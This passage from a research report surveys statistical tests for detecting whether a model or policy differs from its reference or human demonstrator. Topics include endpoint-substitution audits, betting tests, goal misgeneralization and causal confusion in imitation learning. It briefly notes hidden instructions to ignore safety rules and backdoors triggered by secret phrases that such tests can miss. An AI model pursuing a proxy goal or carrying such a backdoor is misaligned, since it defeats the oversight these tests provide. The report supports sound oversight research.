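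The researchers tested the method on 25 prompts at a time, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article that the model continued for up to 50 tokens. The altered models were quantized or watermarked. Watermarking shifts a model's word choices so that the provider can later recognize its text. With an average of 10 answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the median power across these changes was 77.4 percent. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

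It also detected every swap of one model for another among 13 models in every trial, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power was about 75 percent.

### Fine-tuning leaves traces elsewhere

The test also detected small amounts of extra training, even on prompts unrelated to the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 samples of either Wikipedia text or code, then compared it with the original on the Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the code samples, which took 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time.

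This suggests that training that changes a network's behavior in one area often changes its responses elsewhere, which is encouraging for detecting wrong goals. No test can distinguish two policies that behave identically on every test input, but two large networks may rarely do so.

However, such a trace shows up only against a suitable reference. If the reference is the model before fine-tuning, the test shows only that the model was fine-tuned, which its developer already knows. Harmless training also leaves traces. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or harmful questions and answers, and their test detected both kinds of change within the first pass through the data. To attribute a trace to a wrong goal, a developer would need a second model that had received similar training but learned the right goal.

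### Auditing commercial services

In summer 2024, *Model Equality Testing* audited 31 endpoints, each offered by one of nine companies and serving one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost a dollar or less.

They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit precision as faithful, and rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both versions. This rule does not raise the false-alarm rate, because a faithful endpoint matches one of the two versions, and the test wrongly reports a difference from that version no more often than the chosen significance level allows. A developer with several acceptable demonstrators could likewise raise an alarm only if the policy differs significantly from all of them.

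The choice of prompts affected how many endpoints the audit flagged. It flagged eight with Wikipedia prompts alone and another three with coding and chat prompts, which the researchers tried only on the smaller models.

A large MMD did not always mean a large loss of ability. On the coding tasks, MMD explained only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. In one comparison with a high MMD, both versions solved almost none of the problems, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

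Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used the same test on three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The test rejected equality with the official service in 40 of 66 comparisons. They also ran it on endpoints they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was answering, and it raised false alarms in 4.7 percent of cases and missed 18.7 percent of substitutions.

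Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show that passing the test on one kind of input is weak evidence about other kinds. On competition mathematics problems, none of the three resellers differed significantly from the official service. But on medical exam questions, the official service was right 84 percent of the time and the resellers only about 37 percent. On two sets of harmful requests, the test rejected all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that a rejection does not identify its cause, which could be a different model or an unstable service.

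### The rank test as an audit

The Hamming kernel needs several answers to the same prompt from both the service and the reference. The rank test by Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the service, which it ranks among many from the reference. In their experiments, the service answered 100 prompts from real users once each, and the reference answered each prompt 100 times. The MMD test also used 100 answers from the service, ten to each of ten prompts.

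They assumed that a dishonest provider might send only some requests to the altered model, so they averaged each test's power over all shares of altered answers from 0 to 100 percent. A test that ignored the data and rejected 5 percent of the time would score 0.05. A test that detected nothing below an 11 percent share and everything above it would score 0.89.

| Change to the model | Rank test | MMD test |
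|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit weights | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

Both tests easily detected hidden instructions because the instructions changed the answers so much. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test did no better than chance. Its power also depended on the prompts. Its score for 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.392 on user prompts to 0.136 on programming tasks.

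One provider's endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test compared characters position by position, so the missing space shifted every later character, and the test rejected in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test rejected in 21 percent of trials. The rank test rejected in only 19 percent even with the space missing. A language model that imitates a person can differ from that person in equally trivial ways, such as using another kind of quotation mark, so a developer should standardize the formatting before running a test that compares text position by position.

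Even a change of hardware may affect test results. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, the MMD test indicated a difference in 8 to 14 percent of trials and the rank test in 6 to 9 percent, compared with an intended false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

### Fingerprints from simple choices

An auditor who only wants to identify a model can do so with very short answers. When asked for a random number, language models pick some numbers more often than others, and the most common picks differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They used five prompts, each asking for a choice from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colors. They sent each prompt to the service 50 times and compared the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint.

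A chi-squared test, which measures how far observed counts are from expected ones, gives a p-value pⱼ for each prompt. The method then averages tan(π(1/2 − pⱼ)) over the five prompts and converts the average, T, into a combined p-value with p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. Very small p-values become very large numbers in this average, so a single prompt can make the combined p-value small. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 combine to about 0.005. A developer could combine tests on several kinds of game level in the same way, because a wrong goal may show in only one of them.

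Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. In the hardest case, the mean p-value over 1,000 audits was about 0.005, and in most others it was between 0.0001 and 0.001. For four models they studied more closely, the test was correct in more than 99.5 percent of audits, and each audit cost less than five cents.

The same sensitivity made the test reject models that nobody had replaced. Miao and colleagues changed only a model's settings, such as the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. When the system prompt asked for lowercase or direct answers, for example, the test rejected DeepSeek Flash in at least 99 percent of audits. After larger changes, such as giving the model a neutral persona or a long irrelevant text to read first, the test rejected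 GPT-6 Sol every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable under minor changes, but the test still rejected it in up to 31 percent of audits.

A tester comparing a policy with demonstrations therefore has to test the policy under the same conditions the demonstrators worked under. If the demonstrators followed a style guide, the policy should receive the same instructions. Otherwise the test may detect only differences caused by the missing style guide.

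*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with the Hamming-kernel test. The test was run on five unchanged models, each in six configurations with different roles, temperatures and reference documents, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of the 30 cases. It also detected all 60 real substitutions, but this is weak evidence that it can identify substitutions, because it flagged almost all the unchanged models too.

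Their own method raised no false alarms in those 30 cases and detected all 60 substitutions. It uses questions about numerical facts obscure enough that models give different answers, and keeps only those that the reference answers consistently, even if wrongly. It then measures how often the reference's new answers differ from its stored ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened on about 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3 percent. As a precaution, the test sets the normal rate of disagreement at the 99 percent upper confidence bound, which is about 4.4 percent here. It therefore rejects a service only if its answers differ from the stored ones on about 16 of the 224 questions or more.

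Favorite numbers and obscure facts have little to do with a model's goals, so the easiest way to tell two systems apart can be useless for finding out whether their goals differ. But Fang and colleagues' calibration step would be useful with any behavior, because it distinguishes an unusual difference from the reference's normal variation.

### Testing by betting

Developers may want to check a model after every update, or continuously while people use it. An ordinary test has a new chance of a false alarm each time it is run. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a common test to streams of evaluation results, repeating it after every new observation at the 5 percent level without correction. The test raised a false alarm in 67 percent of unchanged streams on one dataset and 75 percent on another.

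Testing by betting avoids this problem. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each new observation. The rules make every bet fair or unfavorable if the null hypothesis is true, so the bettor's expected wealth never rises above 1. The test rejects the null hypothesis once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

Ville's inequality guarantees that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If wealth had more than a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, a bettor who stopped there would have an expected wealth above 1, which such bets cannot produce. The tester can therefore look at the result after every observation and stop at any time.

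Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used this approach to check whether a model had changed. For each prompt, they drew one answer from the original model and one from the new one. An automatic scorer rated each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If the original's score is b and the new model's score is b′, the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of

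S = 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′),

where φ is a small neural network whose output stays between −1/2 and 1/2, which keeps the wealth positive. If both models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so S averages 1. The network learns from earlier prompts which bets would have made the wealth grow fastest, but it never sees the current scores before betting on them.

Suppose φ is −0.4 for a toxic answer and 0 for a harmless one. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when only the new model's answer is toxic, by 0.6 when only the original model's answer is toxic, and otherwise stays the same. If the first happens on 8 percent of prompts and the second on 2 percent, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.08 × ln 1.4 + 0.02 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.0167 per prompt. The wealth then takes about ln 20/0.0167 ≈ 180 prompts to reach 20.

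Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, and saved ten versions of each along the way. For the Llama model, their test detected even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts in almost 80 percent of runs, and it often detected the most altered ones within a few hundred. When the test compared two sets of answers from the same model, false alarms stayed below 5 percent over 4,000 prompts, though this figure is rough because it rests on only 24 runs per model.

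### How much difference to tolerate

A developer may not care about very small changes. Richter and colleagues therefore added a tolerance parameter, ε, and changed the null hypothesis from "no difference" to "a difference of at most ε". They measure the difference as the largest gap between the averages of φ(b) and φ(b′) over all functions φ that the network is allowed to use. This measure resembles the MMD but uses a different family of functions.

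The test then divides each S by e^ε. If the true difference is at most ε, S averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the bets remain fair or unfavorable and Ville's inequality still applies. This division slows detection. In the toxicity example, a tolerance of 0.0038 would lower the average growth from 0.0167 to 0.0129 per prompt and raise the number of prompts needed from about 180 to about 230.

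In one of their experiments, 0.0038 was the estimated difference between Llama 3 and the same model with other sampling settings, including a higher temperature. With this tolerance, the test still detected all five versions that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, all of which had become more toxic. The most toxic had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was even more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. Like the traces of code training on Wikipedia prompts, this shows that training on one task can change behavior elsewhere, but here the score also shows the direction of the change.

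Another experiment monitored translation quality, with the tolerance set to the difference that adding example translations to the prompt would make. The test detected a switch to a much better translation model in nearly all runs after only 100 prompts.

Setting the tolerance ε requires estimating the difference between two distributions, and the estimate can depend on the amount of data. For some of the fine-tuned models, Richter and colleagues found that the estimate was still rising when they had used their entire dataset. A tolerance estimated from a small sample may therefore be too strict.

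The test is not designed to detect isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a secret phrase appears. A wrong goal presents the same problem if it produces different behavior from the intended goal only on very rare inputs. The test also needs a score for the behavior in question, and nobody has a reliable one for behaviors such as deception.

Betting lets the tester search for such inputs without invalidating the test. Each bet only has to be fair given everything that happened before it, so the tester can use earlier results to choose the next prompt, as long as both sides then give fresh answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests for auditors who choose their cases this way. If a policy seems to behave oddly near ledges, the tester could switch to ledge levels without starting a separate experiment.

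### A person in place of the reference model

Several of the audit methods can't be used with human demonstrations without changes. A reference model can answer any prompt any number of times, while a human demonstrator has usually answered only a limited set of prompts, once each.

The Hamming-kernel test needs several reference answers to each prompt, unless the tester combines similar inputs, as Chatterjee and colleagues do. *Model Equality Testing* also usually sets its rejection threshold by drawing many pairs of samples from the reference model to measure how much they differ by chance. If the reference were people instead of a model, this would require thousands of new human answers.

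Miao and colleagues' test needs 50 answers to the same question from the service and 1,000 from the reference. A human demonstrator who answers one question 50 times will remember earlier answers, so the answers won't be independent. Fifty people could each answer once, but the test would then compare the policy with a group instead of one demonstrator.

The rank test adapts much better because it needs many answers from only one side, and the policy can generate these. A hundred held-out demonstrations would match the size of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Their power figures do not apply here, however, because they are for slightly altered copies of one model, and a person's writing may differ from a model's in many more ways.

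Testing by betting also needs only one answer per prompt from the model and one from the demonstrator. A company that keeps collecting demonstrations could bet on each new one as it arrives, before using it for training, and stop testing when the evidence is strong enough.

The null hypothesis of exact equality is a bigger obstacle. It is reasonable in an audit, but with enough demonstrations from a person, a test of it will reject every policy, so a tolerance matters more here. One way to set the tolerance would be to have two people respond to the same inputs and measure how much they differ. The test would then flag a policy only if it differed from a demonstrator by more than another competent person does. This requires a second set of demonstrations, probably a large one given how slowly Richter and colleagues' estimates settled.

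*When Detection Fails* (2025) compares human social media posts with a language model's posts before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning brought the model's posts closer to human posts in length and emoji use, but further from human posts in hashtag use. Human posts averaged about 140 characters, the original model's 230 and the tuned model's 150. The original model used emojis about 11 times as heavily as people did, and the tuned model 1.6 times as heavily. The original model used about three quarters as many hashtags as people did, and the tuned model used less than half as many.

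These averages show how much the result of a test can depend on which feature it scores. A test based on length would need a large sample to distinguish the tuned model's posts from people's, while one based on hashtags might need far fewer posts and would show that tuning had made the match worse. Because the averages cover many posts, they don't show whether the model and a person would respond alike to the same prompt.

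## Does a detected difference mean a wrong goal?

With enough data, a test of exact equality will reject a policy for even a trivial difference from the demonstrator. Suppose a level has two equally short routes, and the demonstrator takes the upper one in 50 percent of runs while the policy takes it in 52 percent. With about 9,800 runs from each, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, even though the policy and the demonstrator pursue the same goal equally well.

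### Harmless reasons for a rejection

Larger harmless differences take much less data to detect. For example, a policy may always give its most probable response where the demonstrator varies, or settle on one good strategy where the demonstrator uses several. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's moves in small mazes with an optimal policy that picks at random among equally good moves. Its measures include the share of the model's moves that are optimal and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that never overlap. If two moves are equally good and the model always makes the same one, all its moves are optimal, but the divergence is 0.31 bits.

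Sometimes a policy differs from its demonstrator because the demonstrator makes mistakes. A human player may occasionally jump too late and fall into a pit, while a policy trained on many such games learns the usual timing and avoids these mistakes. A policy trained further with rewards may surpass its demonstrator. Waymo's benchmark would likewise give a low score to a policy that drove like the recorded humans but avoided their collisions.

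To identify harmless differences, a tester can score both the policy and the demonstrator on the task. If the policy does at least as well as the demonstrator on the inputs where their behavior differs, the difference is probably harmless, provided that the score measures the intended goal.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a developer tests 100 policies, ten of which have learned a wrong goal, and the test has a power of 80 percent, so it flags eight of those ten. If it also flags 81 of the other 90 policies because of harmless differences, only 8 of the 89 flagged policies, or 9 percent, have a wrong goal. Since 10 percent of all the policies have a wrong goal, a flagged policy is slightly less likely to have one than a policy picked at random. Of the 11 policies that pass, two, or 18 percent, have a wrong goal.

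If a tolerance for small differences cuts the rate of harmless rejections to 5 percent without changing the power, the expected number of false alarms falls to 4.5, and 64 percent of alarms are right. If the power instead falls to 50 percent, 53 percent of alarms are right and half of the wrong goals go undetected. A tolerance therefore works well only if wrong goals change what the test measures more than harmless variation does.

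### Wrong goal or lost capability

A large difference can also come from a lack of skill. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in grids with 7 to 15 squares on a side and varying amounts of wall. As the grids became larger and more maze-like, fewer of the model's moves were optimal, and its choices varied more and diverged further from the optimal policy. A test comparing the model with an expert would have detected a difference most easily on the hardest grids, although the task was the same in all of them.

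They then changed the grids in ways that kept the difficulty the same, such as mirroring them, rotating them or swapping the start and the goal. None of their measures changed significantly. A mouse that has learned to run to the upper right corner would fail this check, because mirroring the maze moves the cheese to the upper left. A gap that grows with difficulty but stays the same after mirroring therefore suggests a lack of skill, while one that appears only after mirroring suggests a goal tied to position.

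The consistency of a policy's errors is another clue to whether it has learned a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models at least 30 times on each question and split their errors into bias, the error of the average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. They call the share of error due to variance the error-incoherence. Suppose a policy can finish a level in any of four places, only one of which is right. With squared errors, its error-incoherence is 0 if it always finishes in the same wrong place and 0.5 if it finishes in each place equally often.

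In tests on several models from 2025, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Hägele and colleagues expect capable models to fail on hard tasks more by behaving unpredictably than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. But their tasks were mostly exam questions and programming problems, which weren't designed to create a proxy goal. Consistent errors don't prove a wrong goal either, since a policy pursuing the right goal may get stuck on the same crate every time.

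### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures with a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). In that paper, a system is an agent if a goal predicts its behavior well, and a device if a list of reactions does. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Physics predicts a falling stone's curved path better than the assumption that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well. For the Go-playing network in AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

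Let τ be a trajectory, R a goal that an agent might pursue and d a device. The priors η(R) and η(d) give the plausibility of each goal and each device before the tester sees the trajectory. Then

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over all goals,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over all devices.

If the system is initially equally likely to be an agent or a device, the probability that it is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)). Langosco and colleagues diagnose goal misgeneralization when the policy earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

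The experiment used a grid of 20 × 20 squares, where each possible goal is to reach one particular square. An agent makes a best move for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise. A device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. For agents, the calculation averages the probability of a walk over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If exactly one of four moves is best at each of ten steps and the agent always makes it, this average is 1/11. With 400 equally plausible goals, the agent's goal alone contributes 1/4,400 to p_agt, about 240 times the probability of the same walk under purely random moves.

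The table shows results for four kinds of trajectory. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean the explanation makes the trajectory more probable.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, random moves unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
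| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second kind of trajectory misses the goal but clearly comes from an agent, so the calculation correctly identifies a wrong goal. It also correctly classifies the third kind as a loss of capability.

These are easy cases, because the researchers generated the trajectories by rule instead of training networks. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues also tested the method only in small gridworlds. An agent pursuing a simple proxy goal can also look like a device. On a flat CoinRun level without obstacles, "always press right" would explain the agent's behavior about as well as any goal. The tester therefore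 needs levels where the agent must take detours and jump to reach the suspected goal.

### Return under a suspected proxy goal

A tester who suspects a particular proxy goal can more simply score the policy as if the proxy were the real task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for agents in three maze games. In distinguishing levels, they gave a point for reaching the corner in one game and for reaching the dish in another. They found it difficult to define a proxy goal for the third game, which had keys and chests, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying. At most three chests were within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting too many.

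They also measured the ordinary return on non-distinguishing levels, to check that the agents had learned the basic skills. In both cheese games, every training method gave a high return on these levels. In the key game, every method did except training entirely on distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, proxy scores were high when true scores were low, and vice versa, so the agents that did badly on the real task were still capable of pursuing the proxy. If both scores had been low, the agents might have lost their skills or been pursuing a proxy that nobody had thought of.

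The check needs a baseline, because a policy can reach an object by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it ignored the coin. Their CoinRun agent missed it somewhat less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the right-hand end in training. The coin may therefore have slightly influenced an agent that mostly ran right.

A high proxy score is also weak evidence if the proxy is easy to satisfy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a policy's decisions than random guessing does. For a mouse that chooses between left and right and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the score is

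0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts their moves equally well. In a small grid, enlarging the goal region lowered even the best policy's score for reaching it, because more policies would have done well without aiming for it.

### Features tied to goals

Testing which object a policy reaches, instead of every action it takes, removes many harmless differences in timing and route. It can also reveal a preference that doesn't show up in overall performance. Arghal and colleagues tested their model on grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key, and on identical grids without the key. The model's share of optimal moves was about the same with the key (76 percent) as without it (74 percent), but it picked up the key in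 67 percent of runs. In another grid with a useless key, the model picked up the key in only 17 percent of runs, but 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward the key.

The model might prefer that route even without the key, so a tester should compare how often it takes the route in the grid with the key and in an identical grid without it. The 67 percent rate is suspicious only if the rate without the key is lower.

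However, the test ignores how the policy reaches the object. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a robot that picks up the right bag of chips but grips it hard enough to crush the chips. A test that records only which object the robot picks up would pass this robot.

The choice of features can also predetermine the result. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so it is uninformative to say that a language model has the goal of producing the text it produces. But if the tester doesn't measure what the policy is pursuing, the policy may seem to have almost no goal. A developer could use a few goal-related features to trigger alarms and keep the full records to investigate each alarm.

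### Effect sizes and the inputs behind them

A p-value doesn't show how large a difference is. Suppose a player takes the coin in 90 of 100 games and the agent in 70. The p-value is about 0.0004, and a 95 percent confidence interval puts the gap between 9 and 31 percentage points. Now suppose the player takes the upper of two equally good routes in 50 percent of 100,000 runs and the agent in 51 percent of another 100,000. The p-value is far smaller, about 0.000008, but the gap is only between 0.6 and 1.4 points and has no consequences, so the developer should investigate the difference in coin-taking first.

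An average gap can also hide where the problem is. Suppose the player's success rate exceeds the agent's by 2 points in 80 percent of levels, by 10 points in the 15 percent with long jumps, and by 80 points in the 5 percent where the coin is on a ledge. The average gap is 7.1 points, and the ledge levels account for 56 percent of it. A developer who grouped the levels by features such as difficulty and coin position would find the large gap on the ledge levels.

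A map of where the policy fails can suggest the cause. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents did well only when the cheese was near its usual corner, which is consistent with a goal tied to that corner. Others succeeded at most positions but failed at isolated ones, which could reflect gaps in skill. The tester should confirm either pattern with new runs.

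### Do developers need to attribute a goal?

Plaut argues that a wrong goal matters only because it predicts bad behavior later, and that an agent's true goal can't be observed directly and may not even be a coherent concept. On this view, developers should ask whether good behavior carries over to new situations, which they can test directly.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or later, and these are all different goals. In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy for getting cheese as any other, so the mouse's behavior can't show whether it wants cheese.

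The main reply is that an attributed goal predicts behavior on untested inputs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) stresses that these include situations where thorough safety testing is impractical. Suppose the cheese is always in the corner during training, and a mouse choosing between two directions heads there 95 percent of the time. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, "cheese" and "corner" both score 0.49. If the tester then places the cheese at random and the mouse still heads for the corner, "corner" keeps its score while "cheese" falls to 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be those that still predict behavior after such a change.

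In CoinRun, for example, Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. The critic gave the highest values to situations next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. These values implied that the agent would stop at the permeable wall, but it kept going, as "run right" predicted.

But knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its behavior. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical system chooses between treatment A, which succeeds in 40 percent of the observed patients, and treatment B, which succeeds in 60 percent. New patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of how the treatments work fit the existing data exactly. Under the first, A succeeds in 20 percent of the new patients and B in 80 percent, while under the second, A succeeds in 80 percent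 and B in 40 percent. A system whose goal is to maximize successes would choose B under the first model and A under the second, so an observer who has correctly identified that goal still can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out a system's decision, assuming the system knows what its actions do in the original environment and always picks what seems best. This is generally easier if the new condition was already common in the data. Looking inside the system may also help. Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to decode the agent's and goal's positions from their model's internal activity. They recovered a coarse map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Some moves that look like pursuit of a wrong goal may therefore come from errors in the model's map.

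Plaut's position seems right for deciding whether to hold back a policy, since a car that leaves the road is dangerous whatever its goal. Attributing a goal is more useful for choosing the next test, because a few candidate goals can help testers find revealing inputs when there are too many to try them all. Plaut agrees that trying to be safe and failing is different from not trying. The difference affects the remedy, since practice at jumping won't help an agent that ignores the coin.

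## When does the test miss a policy that will diverge?

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light is an almost perfect sign of braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives on its own, it never brakes, because the light stays off until the brake is used. A network trained on the same recordings with the dashboard covered has to watch for pedestrians, and it drives well. The first network's error is called causal confusion, which means that a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions without causing them.

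Held-out demonstrations barely reveal the problem, because the human driver still operates the brake in them. Suppose a recorded stop lasts 100 frames, the driver brakes from frame 41 to frame 80, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. A policy that brakes when the light is on brakes from frame 42 to frame 81, so it agrees with the driver on 98 of the 100 frames. Both brake for 40 frames, so a test that compares how often they brake finds no difference.

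The most useful frame is 41, where a pedestrian is in the road and the light is still off. If the tester compares only frames like this, five are enough for a one-sided p-value of 1/32. But the tester has to choose them by what they show, not by whether the driver started braking in them.

### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues measured the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two policies with the same network design on the same demonstrations. One policy also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. Every policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the previous action approached the demonstrator's score, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well,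 or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in actual play.

The researchers had planted the misleading clue in these tasks. They also reproduce results from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which policies drove a car through the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The extra input in that experiment was a record of the car's own recent positions, which a designer might well include. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the demonstrator's actions, so lower is better.

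| | With position history | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, but all three driving measures favor the policy that predicted worse.

The test assumes that held-out demonstrations resemble the situations the policy will meet. That assumption fails here because the demonstrator's own actions helped produce the situations in the demonstrations. Letting the policy drive by itself fixes this, but the tester then needs the demonstrator's responses to the situations the policy reaches. The tester can also change only the suspicious part of the input, for instance by switching the brake light on and off in the same picture. A human driver would brake for the pedestrian either way, so if the policy's braking changes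 with the light, the tester has found the problem without a new demonstration.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Often nobody knows which part of the input is misleading. To address this, de Haan and colleagues propose first training a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs. During training, they hide inputs at random and indicate to the network which ones are missing. In Pong, where 30 numbers summarize each frame, this gives about a billion (2³⁰) possible policies.

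The next step, called targeted intervention, is to find the right subset of inputs by experiment. If the game provides a score, the program plays complete games with different subsets, uses linear regression to estimate which inputs raise or lower the score, and then concentrates on the promising subsets. If an expert is available instead, the program queries the expert about the situations where policies using different subsets disagree most, and keeps the subset that best predicts the answers.

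In the two control tasks, playing episodes with different subsets of the inputs identified the correct ones after tens of episodes. In two of the three Atari games, this method raised the score to that of a policy that used the same compressed images without the clue. Asking the expert also helped in the control tasks, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but did not work in the Atari games. The researchers think this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect proxy for a good score, which is also a weakness of the statistical test.

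The method needs inputs that keep relevant facts separate from irrelevant ones. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one control task so that each number mixed several facts, the score after questioning the expert fell from −140 to −165. They also tested the method only in fairly simple, artificial settings. A tester can still use one step of it without retraining the policy under test, which is to find situations where policies with different inputs disagree. These situations are good candidates for distinguishing inputs.

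### Copycat policies

A policy can make the same kind of mistake without a brake light if it can infer the demonstrator's last action from several recent frames. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. The recorded actions are a long run of braking followed by a long run of accelerating. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when braking changes to accelerating. Its accuracy over 200 frames is 99.5 percent, but it would never leave the traffic light if it were driving the car itself.

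They looked for this habit in six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In every case, the prediction error was lower for the imitating policy than for the demonstrator, by a factor ranging from about 3 for a running robot to almost 40 for a humanoid. The more repetitive a policy was compared with its demonstrator, the lower its reward tended to be, and some of the running robots never started to move.

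To keep the policy from copying the previous action, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover that action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. Some information about the previous action is useful for choosing the next one, so they also gave the second network the next action. Training then doesn't push the policy to discard the information that the two actions share.

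Held-out demonstrations can be misleading. For a one-legged hopping robot, the ordinary policy predicted the demonstrator's next action with an average squared error of 0.00089 and earned a reward of 293. The policy trained against copying had an error of 0.00948, more than ten times as large, but earned 683. A test on held-out demonstrations would be more likely to reject the second policy, although it hopped better.

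Here the test fails because it uses held-out demonstrations, where the recent frames record a competent demonstrator's choices rather than the policy's own, as they would in use. The tester can fix this by letting the policy run long enough to need a change of action, and comparing whole runs. How predictable each action is from earlier ones would be a good feature to compare, since it identified the copycats in all six robots.

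### Later remedies

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made progress on particular forms of causal confusion but has not solved the general problem. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing 15 Atari games, then trained networks to focus on the same parts of the screen. When the previous action was visible on the screen, this raised scores by an average of 27 percent over ordinary behavioral cloning. But in 14 of the 15 games, their policy still scored lower with the previous action visible than without it, and in one game its score fell from 1,123 to 437. They note that the method is not designed for copycat policies, where the misleading information is spread over time.

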